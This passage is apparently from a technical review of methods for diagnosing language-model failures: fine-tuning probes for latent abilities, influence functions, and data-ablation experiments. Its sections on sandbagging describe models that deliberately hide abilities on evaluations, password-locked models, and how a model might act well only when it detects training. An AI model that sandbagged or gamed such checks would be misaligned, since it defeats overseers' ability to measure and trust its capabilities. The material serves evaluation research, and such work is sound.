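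Before using a probe, an investigator should therefore look for the simplest rule that could pass the test. In the most extreme case, every answer on the test is the same. A model can learn to give that answer from a few examples, so its score doesn't show whether it can do the task.

Some results don't fit the three outcomes. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that judged statements about tables and was based on RoBERTa, an early language model. It scored 75% on the standard test, but a model that saw only the statements scored 60%, so clues in the wording could account for much of its success. Fine-tuning on altered tables and statements didn't stop the model from relying on such clues, and lowered its overall performance. The failure to adapt suggests a basic weakness and the lower performance suggests a conflict between the datasets,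 but either one could have caused the other.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A large language model learns so much in pretraining that it may well have an ability it doesn't show. If fine-tuning on a few examples improves its answers, the training may have revealed that ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both cases can produce the same poor score before training and the same good score afterwards.

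If fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had, the original failure had another cause, such as a wrong rule, bad labels or an unclear prompt. But if fine-tuning taught the ability, the original model did lack it, even though the gap was easy to close.

The type of training doesn't show whether the model already had the ability either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Yue and colleagues' repeated sampling suggested that reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common, despite its reputation for discovering new behaviour.

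Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can reveal an ability. A model given "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example shows which kind of reply the user wants. If the model had eight equally likely ways of responding and only one fits the example, the example removes three bits of uncertainty. But it teaches almost no arithmetic, so if the model then adds other numbers correctly, the ability must already have been present.

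### Limiting how much the training can teach

The simplest control is to use very few examples, since one worked problem rarely contains enough information to teach a skill. But Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They trained several models on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most of them then won nearly every game. The opponent always responded to the same moves the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game it had seen.

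Another option is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments that trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. This recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. Most of the ability must therefore have been in the model already, unless the test had a shortcut that small.

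A more direct check is to fine-tune a comparison model that lacks the ability on the same examples. If it improves just as much, the examples probably taught the task or a shortcut. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 examples of step-by-step reasoning from another model, DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version improved substantially at reasoning, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved slightly or got worse.

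This suggests that the largest model already had some of the ability, because the examples were not enough to teach it to the others. However, larger models may also learn new skills from fewer examples. The large model still improved when only 0.03% as many of its parameters were trained, so the improvement is unlikely to come from extra room for storing new information, but it could still come from faster learning. A better comparison would be a model of the same size that had never been trained on the relevant material, though few investigators can afford to train one.

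### Testing on something the examples could not have taught

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter control. They tested whether "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, erased facts or only made them harder to reach. One of their datasets paired major twentieth-century events with the years they happened. After applying an unlearning method, they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

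Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods by retraining the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then testing it on the others. Learning when one event happened doesn't help much in dating an unrelated one, so if the model gets better at the facts it wasn't retrained on, it must still have known them. They divided its accuracy on those facts by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

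A ratio of 88% is high, but a model that has forgotten everything would still get a ratio well above zero by guessing. On a test with four options, it would score about 25%, so if the original model scores 80%, the ratio would be about 31%.

Earlier researchers had measured how quickly a model relearned the missing facts. Deeb and Roger object that this measure lacks a baseline, because if a model recovers after 50 steps, nobody knows how many it would have needed had the facts really been gone. Testing on facts that are independent of the training examples mostly avoids this problem. It also allows longer training, since the examples don't contain the answers to the test.

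Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret for skills than for facts, because a model that trains on some long-division problems and then solves others might have learned long division from the examples. Investigators can instead train a model on one type of task and test it on another. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) did this with models that had hidden abilities in both maths and programming. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered performance in the other, and a few programming solutions are unlikely to have taught much maths.

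This control can mislead in both directions. Taylor and colleagues found that one programming demonstration raised an ordinary Llama model's score on a reasoning test by 10 percentage points, as much as a demonstration from the reasoning test itself. A gain on another task can therefore come from something general, such as a better way of setting out answers. They also studied a model that hid its ability only on computer-security puzzles. Training it on other tasks didn't raise its puzzle scores, even though it had the skills to do much better.

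### Wrong labels and learning curves

Fine-tuning changes a model even when the examples are bad, so an investigator should check that any improvement comes from the correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated their probe with poor answers from a weaker model. Accuracy rose slightly on two of four tasks, although these answers should not have improved it. The rise was small compared with the gain from good answers, but without this control they would have credited all of that gain to the quality of the answers.

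Fine-tuning on random labels serves a similar purpose. If accuracy rises as much with shuffled answers as with correct ones, the model probably learned only the format of the test, or the fine-tuning disrupted a behavior that was lowering accuracy. Either would be evidence that the ability was already present, since shuffled answers can't teach the model how to do the task.

Donoway and colleagues turned the shape of the learning curve into a measure of how much a model has to learn. They start from the model's surprise at a label, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that label. A model with no idea which of four options is right has a surprise of 2 bits. They measure its surprise at each training label before it trains on that label, then compare the total with its performance after training:

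excess description length = total surprise at n training labels − n × average surprise at new labels after training

The table compares two invented models. Both start with an average surprise of 2 bits and end at 0.2 bits, which corresponds to about 87% confidence in the right answer. One reaches 0.2 bits after a single example, while the other improves steadily over 100 examples.

| Model | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
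|---|---|---|
| Already had the ability | 1.8 bits, or 0.18 per example | 1.8 bits, or 0.018 per example |
| Learned the ability gradually | 1 bit, or 0.1 per example | 91 bits, or 0.9 per example |

After 100 examples the two models perform equally well, but the second has absorbed about 50 times as much information. The amount absorbed per example falls for the first model and rises for the second. With random labels, surprise stays at 2 bits and the measure stays near zero, however long training lasts.

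Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most convincing experiment, they taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then gave it a new task that required that skill. The learning curve changed from the pattern seen when training teaches an ability to the pattern seen when it reveals one, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill, they could be confident about what the two patterns meant. *Bits That Count* extends the measure to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, with similar results.

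The measure depends on training settings such as the learning rate, so comparisons are fair only when these stay the same. A model can also learn the required format quickly, before it starts learning the task, which makes early training look like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

Shortcuts are a bigger problem, because the measure doesn't distinguish understanding from pattern matching. Three rules about "more than" and "less than" contain very little information, so a model that learned them in Liu and colleagues' test would probably seem to have had the ability already.

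### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

To test how well these probes work, researchers need models with abilities they don't normally show. Only a few natural cases are known, so most studies use models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. Researchers do this work mainly because they are concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, but the results are also relevant to failures that involve no deception.

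On tasks with long answers, such as maths and programming, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single demonstration. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter conveys less than a full solution. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Models fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below the hidden level, and adding more such answers didn't close the gap.

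The demonstrations also have to suit the model. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never brought a model to its full performance, but fine-tuning on answers from a strong version of the same model did. An investigator with only the reference answers would have underestimated the model's ability.

Investigators who lack good demonstrations but can recognize a good answer can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. They had less success in maths, where the model started out imitating a much weaker model and rarely produced a correct solution that could be rewarded.

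Taylor and colleagues made the task more realistic by giving one team five models to investigate without telling it which ones hid abilities. Two of the models did. A single demonstration brought out the full ability of both, though the result for the second model's hidden skill comes from a later analysis because the team ran out of time to try it. But the demonstrations also helped some of the three ordinary models, one by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Partly for this reason, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

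These gains are false alarms only when the question is whether a model is hiding an ability. They are useful for finding out what a model can do, because an ordinary model that improves by 10 points after one example may have been underperforming.

However, some of the gains were probably too large. On the security puzzles, one demonstration raised the second model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13. The demonstration may have brought out abilities that the password did not reach, or taught the model something new. The team also trained for many rounds and kept the one with the highest test score, which may have inflated the results. If training changed nothing and a model with 50% accuracy took ten tests of 100 new questions each, its best score would average about 58%. Choosing the round on one set of questions and reporting its score on another avoids this inflation.

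In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) altered a model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its parameters. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On models that another team had built, it recovered 99% and 94% in two cases but only 44% in a third.

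*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studies cases where the supervisor is less capable than the model and can't fully check its work. Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning reliably recovered hidden abilities in maths, science and programming. According to MATS, a research programme that lists the study, reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit the reward, and demonstrations alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Even the combination depended on the model being unable to tell training from normal use.

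### Why natural cases may be harder

These recovery rates probably overstate how well fine-tuning on a few examples would work on an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks well, so the good behaviour may have been unusually easy to recover. A model that picked up a skill from a few scattered pages of pretraining data has had no such training. For this reason, they consider their results less informative about ordinary failures than about deliberate ones.

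A password is also a very simple condition. In an ordinary model, whether an ability appears could depend on the topic, the wording and the length of the conversation together, and training on a few examples might remove only some of these dependencies. The hidden-ability models also tended to give good answers occasionally without the password, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward.

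Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with small models on an artificial task. Some models had hidden their abilities from the start of training, while others learned to hide them later. Recovering the abilities took two to four times as many examples in the first group. The total was still small, so a more deeply rooted failure may be harder to reverse but still reversible.

A model that underperforms for its own reasons could make recovery harder in a different way. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might adapt to the fine-tuning test, for example by doing well on anything that looks like training and badly elsewhere. Their models could not do this because they followed a fixed habit.

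### Why a failed probe proves less

If fine-tuning on a few examples succeeds, and the controls are good, it shows that the model already had the ability. A failure is less conclusive, because a different method, or different examples or settings, might have worked. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, an investigator has to argue that no reasonable method would have worked.

Missing an ability more often weakens a probe's negative results far more than its positive ones. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some ability, and that a probe detects it 90% of the time when it is present and wrongly suggests it 10% of the time when it is absent. The chance that the model has the ability is then 90% after a success and 10% after a failure. If natural cases are harder and the probe detects the ability only 60% of the time, with the same rate of false positives, the chance is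 86% after a success and 31% after a failure.

Taylor and colleagues' second model illustrates the danger. Training on other tasks didn't raise its score on the security puzzles, so the team classified it as ordinary.

An investigator can make a negative result more convincing by first trying the same test on an ability that the model is known to have but doesn't show. If the test fails to reveal that ability, its failure to reveal the one in question is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Trying several kinds of training also helps, particularly when their weaknesses differ. Le and colleagues' method illustrates this, because an earlier comparison had found that changing a model's internal activity did not work.

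AI developers depend on negative results when they argue that a model is too limited to be dangerous. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to support such a claim. One is to prompt a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, which is convenient because developers can use the same version for many tests. The other is to fine-tune the model for the specific task. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered abilities on multiple-choice questions that worked examples in the prompt did not, which favours fine-tuning when good demonstrations exist.

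Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended work such as research, and the model's attempts may also be hard to judge. Even where demonstrations exist, Taylor and colleagues note that examples from another model can disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working through a problem. A flat or lower score after fine-tuning may then reflect damage from the fine-tuning itself. Repeating the original test, as Liu and colleagues did, helps to catch this. If the model has also become worse at things it could do before, the investigator should change the examples or train more gently before concluding that it lacks the ability.

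## Tracing a failure to training examples with influence functions

A fine-tuning probe can rule out a missing ability, but it doesn't distinguish between the other causes. Reading the training data might show which one is responsible, but the investigator would need to know which of several million examples to read. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight in training, so investigators can use it to rank examples by how much they seem to have contributed to a particular failure. The method requires access to the model's parameters as well as its training data.

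### From retraining to a formula

Ideally, an investigator would remove each training example in turn, retrain the model and see whether the failure goes away. With a million examples, that would take a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates, without retraining, how removing an example would change the model.

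A model with parameters θ has loss L(z, θ) on an example z, and the loss is higher the worse the model does. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over n examples, and θ* is the value of θ that minimizes this average. The query q is the output the investigator wants to explain.

1. The target is the change in the loss on q when z is removed and the model retrained, L(q, θ without z) − L(q, θ*).
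2. Instead of removing z outright, give it a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes the average loss plus ε × L(z, θ). Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes z completely.
3. At a minimum, the slope of this total is zero for every parameter. It has to stay zero as ε changes, which determines how fast the parameters move: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Combining this with the slope of the loss on q gives the rate at which that loss changes: −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).
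5. Multiplying by −1/n, the change in weight that removes z, gives the estimate.

change in loss on q after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∇L(z) | The gradient for the training example: how fast its loss rises as each parameter increases |
| ∇L(q) | The same for the query |
| ᵀ | Multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products |
| H | The Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ* |
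| H⁻¹ | The inverse of H, which gives more weight to changes in the parameters that the rest of the training data barely resist |

The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so researchers usually drop it and call the rest the influence score. With this sign, a positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on q, so z supports that output. To explain a failure, the investigator can use the model's wrong answer as the query and look at the examples with the highest scores. If the query is the correct answer instead, the suspect examples are those with the most negative scores. Koh and Liang used the opposite sign, so in papers that follow them a positive score means the example is harmful.

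### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has ten labels. Nine equal 1, and someone mistyped the tenth as 11. The model has one parameter, θ, which it predicts every time, and its loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)². The average loss is lowest at the mean of the labels, so θ* = 2.

The gradient for a label y is θ − y, so the bad label's gradient is 2 − 11 = −9. The Hessian is 1. Removing the bad label should therefore change θ by (1/10) × 1 × (−9) = −0.9, giving an estimate of 1.1. Refitting on the other nine labels gives exactly 1.0.

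The estimate falls short because it uses the rate of change at the start, and θ moves faster as the bad label loses weight. The error shrinks quickly in larger datasets. With 999 labels of 1 and one label of 11, the estimate is 1.00001.

Suppose the query is a new case whose correct answer is 1. The model predicts 2, so its loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The formula predicts that removing the bad label will change this loss by −0.9, and that removing any one of the good labels will change it by +0.1. The true changes are −0.5 and about +0.12. The formula identifies the bad label but predicts almost twice the true effect of removing it, which would make the loss negative, an impossible result. Influence scores are generally better at finding suspect examples than at predicting the effect of removing them.

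### What the scores estimate in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached the only minimum of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits that meets these conditions. Neural networks don't meet them, because they have many equally good solutions and training usually stops before reaching any of them, so H may have no usable inverse (*Steering by Influence*, 2026). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

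The usual remedy has two parts. Researchers replace H with a related table, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never curves downwards for common loss functions. They then add a small constant to its diagonal, called damping, to make sure it has an inverse. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why the resulting scores still disagree with real retraining, and found five reasons:

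- Retraining starts from fresh random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their current values.
- If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
- Computing the inverse introduces numerical error.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, namely what would happen if training continued from the current parameters with less weight on z and a penalty for moving far from the current parameters and predictions. In one respect this may be the better quantity to estimate, because it leaves out the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with z.

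However, blaming a failure on certain training examples implies that the model would have turned out differently without them, and influence scores estimate that difference only indirectly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

Even perfectly accurate influence scores can fail to reveal the cause of a failure when many training examples have the same effect. If a model can learn the same mistake from any of fifty documents, all fifty can get low scores, because removing any one of them barely changes the model.

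### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. That is too many to store, so researchers use substitutes for the full matrix. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) explains the most common ones.

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing: the score is how closely the two gradients point in the same direction | None |
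| TrackStar | A table of how gradient entries vary together across the training examples and queries, adjusted to play down patterns that dominate the queries | One pass through the training data |
| K-FAC | The Gauss–Newton matrix, with a separate block for each layer and each block built from two small tables | One pass |
| EK-FAC | The same, with a correction to the estimated curvature | Two passes |

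K-FAC saves memory by replacing each layer's block of the matrix with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each. This approximation treats the inputs and gradients as independent and ignores interactions between layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time.

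Sindlinger and colleagues also compress the gradients and scale each one to the same length. Without scaling, a few examples with very large gradients could rank near the top for every query.

### Reading the ranked examples

Once the investigator has ranked the training examples by influence, someone has to read the top ones and decide what they have in common. Three patterns are informative, though each can mislead.

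If many of the top examples have wrong labels, the failure may come from label error. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested this by relabelling a fifth of the nines in a set of handwritten digits as fours. For one nine that the model then misread, the ten most harmful training images were all relabelled nines. A cut-off on each training image's average score across all the misread images flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

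Influence functions worked less well on chest X-rays than on digits. The researchers gave wrong labels to a fifth of the images that showed fluid around the lungs. Of the ten images ranked most harmful for one misdiagnosis, only three had wrong labels, and a random choice would have included one or two. The digit result may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had chosen a model that wrong labels clearly harmed.

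Harmful examples can also have correct labels. In the original digit data, a four that the model misclassified as a two had several harmful neighbours that were real twos of a similar shape. Koh and Liang point out that examples with high loss have more influence, so correctly labelled but unusual examples tend to rank highly.

Some investigators calculate self-influence, the influence of each example on its own loss, which requires no query. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled examples often have high self-influence because the model has to adjust to fit them, while other data support the correctly labelled ones. Myrtakis (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, confirmed that self-influence finds mislabelled examples, but found that no existing influence signal detects anomalous ones.

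Self-influence works poorly when label errors follow a pattern. The ideal learner gave each foreign invoice a 60% probability of being spam, so its prediction is off by 0.4 for invoices wrongly labeled "spam" and by 0.6 for correctly labeled ones. If the learner treats these invoices as a single group, self-influence is proportional to the square of the prediction error, so the correct labels look more suspicious than the wrong ones (0.36 versus 0.16).

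Using a blocked invoice as the query gives a better result. The mislabelled invoices support the decision to block it, with scores proportional to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the correctly labelled ones oppose it, at −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24, so the mislabelled invoices rank higher. The reader still has to recognize that their labels are wrong, and someone who shares the annotators' misconception will not.

A second pattern, correct examples that share a proxy, suggests misgeneralization. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) was an early attempt to find proxies this way. But a shared feature may reflect how the method works rather than what the model learned. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note that the most influential examples in the 2020 paper often shared many words with the test input.

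The proxy may also appear throughout the training data. In the conversations about greatest common divisors, for example, the assistant always agreed with the user, so the top ten examples would show agreement whatever rule the model had learned. An investigator should compare the top examples with a random sample and count a shared feature as evidence only if it is more common in the top examples than in the sample.

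The third pattern is a list with nothing relevant on it, which suggests a coverage gap, although the method may have missed relevant examples that do exist. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents taught each fact. They then checked what share of a fact's documents appeared at the top of its ranking.

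With one document per fact, EK-FAC found 70% of the documents and TRAK, another gradient-based method, found about 90%. With fifty documents per fact, EK-FAC found 45% and TRAK under 10%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. An investigator who relied on TRAK might have wrongly concluded that the training data contained nothing on the subject.

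Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging scores over a whole document when only a few of its words state the fact. The standard loss makes this worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident, so the words that taught the model a fact stand out less the better it has learned that fact. For a word predicted with 99% probability, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under an alternative loss based on log-odds. Switching to that loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each document raised one simple method's success rate from 1% to 100% in one setting.

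Ordinary keyword search also did well in this study because the invented functions had distinctive names. An investigator who suspects a coverage gap should therefore search the training data for relevant terms before accepting an empty list of influential examples. They should also check that the influence method can find the source of something the model is known to have learned.

### Testing whether influence finds the right examples

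Even a plausible list may not contain the examples that taught the model. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test of this for language models trained from scratch. They proceeded in three stages:

1. Isolate a property, such as a grammatical rule, by finding the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. If only the full model gets a test question right, assume that it learned the answer from them.
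3. Rank the training sentences by their influence on that question, and count how many of the top ten come from the set that the second model never saw.

The models were versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers tested four points of grammar using pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself." They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. This subtraction should cancel out whatever the two sentences have in common.

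The table gives the results for the largest model. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The last three columns show what share of the top ten sentences contained the property.

| Property | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
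| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC performed best on all four. In a smaller comparison, EK-FAC's correction made almost no difference, which suggests that the correction isn't worth a second pass through the data. Keyword search found 100% of the sentences for "himself" and similar words, as expected, because the researchers had identified those sentences by looking for the words.

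The results for facts were weaker. The researchers used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and removed sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, or only one of them if that name was fairly rare. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names for a model trained on a general collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

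Part of the difficulty may lie in the second stage. The Wikipedia model got 261 facts right when trained with the sentences and wrong when trained without them, but the reverse was true for 158 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name can help with other questions, since a model that has never seen "Warsaw" won't choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, with the data in a different order each time. If chance changes were equally common in both directions, more than half of the 261 facts might have little to do with the missing sentences, and no method could trace those facts to them.

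The grammar results are also somewhat uncertain. For word order in questions, a manual check found that the filter caught only 62% of the relevant sentences, and that only 62% of the sentences it caught were relevant. Some hits were therefore counted as misses, and vice versa.

Many other top-ranked sentences were more loosely related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", since both link "boy" to a masculine word. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names. This may reflect how the model works, because a model can often guess a capital from how frequently a city appears. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute their high ranking to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

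An investigator reading such a list might reasonably suspect a coverage gap or a proxy, even though the training data contained direct statements of the fact. The method had also scored only a sample of about 5 million of the well over 100 million sentences in the base data, so many relevant sentences could not appear in the list.

Ranking by the score for the correct sentence alone, without subtracting the score for the other answer, worked about as well for facts, question word order and "there are", but much worse for "anymore" and "himself". Subtraction is easy when diagnosing a factual error, because the investigator usually knows both the wrong answer and the right one. It is harder for behaviour such as flattery, which has no single correct alternative.

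### Measuring influence on a concept

Flattery also varies in its wording, and a score based on one flattering reply will partly reflect whatever else that reply mentions. Kowal and colleagues addressed this by measuring influence on a concept inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction v in the activity of one of the model's layers. If a(x) is that activity when the model processes a text x, the concept's strength is v · a(x). The new score replaces the gradient of the loss on the query with the gradient of this strength:

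concept influence = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In one test, a model fine-tuned on harmful opinions gave advice on violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the training data into topics using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features. Standard influence functions identified legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Measuring influence on an "evil" direction instead identified historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, mostly in the harmful half of the data.

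Concept influence took almost exactly as long to compute as standard influence, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, though shortcuts that compare activations directly were up to 20 times faster. Concept influence generally did better than standard influence when the researchers removed the top-ranked examples and retrained, including on harmful medical advice, but its advantage was less clear on a real dataset of assistant conversations.

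This could help diagnose misgeneralization, because an investigator who suspects that the model learned a proxy can measure each training example's influence on that proxy. If the examples that most strengthen "agree with the user" are cases where the user was right, the failure is more likely to come from a wrong rule than from wrong labels. But the investigator has to choose the concept first. A search for "evil" examples will return the most evil-looking ones in the data whether or not they caused the failure, and the direction v may represent something that only correlates with the concept.

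### Disagreement between methods

Concept influence and standard influence often rank the same data quite differently. The correlation between them was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) made a much wider comparison, applying 12 methods to seven language models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. For each combination of model and task, every method ranked the same 1,000 documents.

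The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text similarity as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common. Methods within a family mostly represented the documents in similar ways, but their rankings were only moderately similar. These patterns varied little between models, so they probably reflect the methods more than the models.

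Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. They concluded that methods whose full rankings barely correlate can still agree on the relative importance of individual documents.

That conclusion may be too favorable. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranks documents in reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. Good prediction with almost no average correlation could mean that two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in roughly opposite orders on others. An investigator who swapped one method for the other might then mistake the lowest-ranked documents for the highest-ranked.

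The researchers also looked at which documents the methods treated as similar. Keyword methods often matched on standard phrases in the prompts. Gradient-based methods, among others, sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cut-off date, perhaps because both are stock replies that don't solve a task. Someone investigating why a model refuses harmless questions could find this grouping useful or dismiss it as noise.

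Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so when two methods disagree, their comparison can't show which is closer to the truth. Retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining to check its attributions.

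## Removing data and retraining

When two attribution methods trace a failure to different training examples, an investigator can remove each set in turn, retrain the model and see whether the failure goes away. This method, called data ablation, directly measures the effect of removing the examples, which influence scores only estimate.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose an investigator suspects that 1,000 of a model's 10,000 training examples taught it to flatter users. If a model retrained without them flatters less, that isn't enough to blame them, because the new model also trained on less data, for fewer steps and from a different random start. A fair comparison has five steps:

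1. Choose the suspect group and the test for the failure before retraining, so that chance results can't influence the choice.
2. Train several models on all the data, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples.
3. Train the same number of models without the suspect group.
4. Train as many again without 1,000 examples picked at random. If these improve just as much, the suspect group is not to blame.
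5. Give every model the same number of training steps, repeating some of the remaining examples if necessary.

The last step matters because a model that trains for less time learns less of everything, including bad behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers about one narrow subject. In most cases, the better a model fitted those answers, the worse it behaved on other subjects. Removing any data could therefore appear to fix the problem if it shortened training.

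Several seeds are necessary because identical data can produce noticeably different models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (*DataDecide*, 2025) trained a billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 collections of text. For some collections, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 4-point improvement could easily be luck. Comparing the averages of twelve runs on each side reduces that standard deviation to 0.8 points.

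### Why removing one example usually changes nothing

The effect of removing a single training example is usually too small to detect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, retrained image classifiers, leaving out one training image each time. Although the training sets had only 150 or 500 images, the effect of removing one was often smaller than the variation from random starting parameters and data order. Images with a consistent effect were rare. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of models needed to estimate an effect grows with the inverse square of the desired error, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

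Even with perfect measurements, single removals can miss the cause if several examples teach the same thing. Suppose two groups of 60 examples, A and B, teach the same mistake, and each example has an independent 5% chance of teaching it on its own. A model trained on n of these examples learns the mistake with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Removed | Chance that the model learns the mistake | Reduction |
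|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | – |
| One example | 99.8% | 0.01 points |
| Group A | 95.4% | 4.4 points |
| Group B | 95.4% | 4.4 points |
| Both groups | 0% | 99.8 points |

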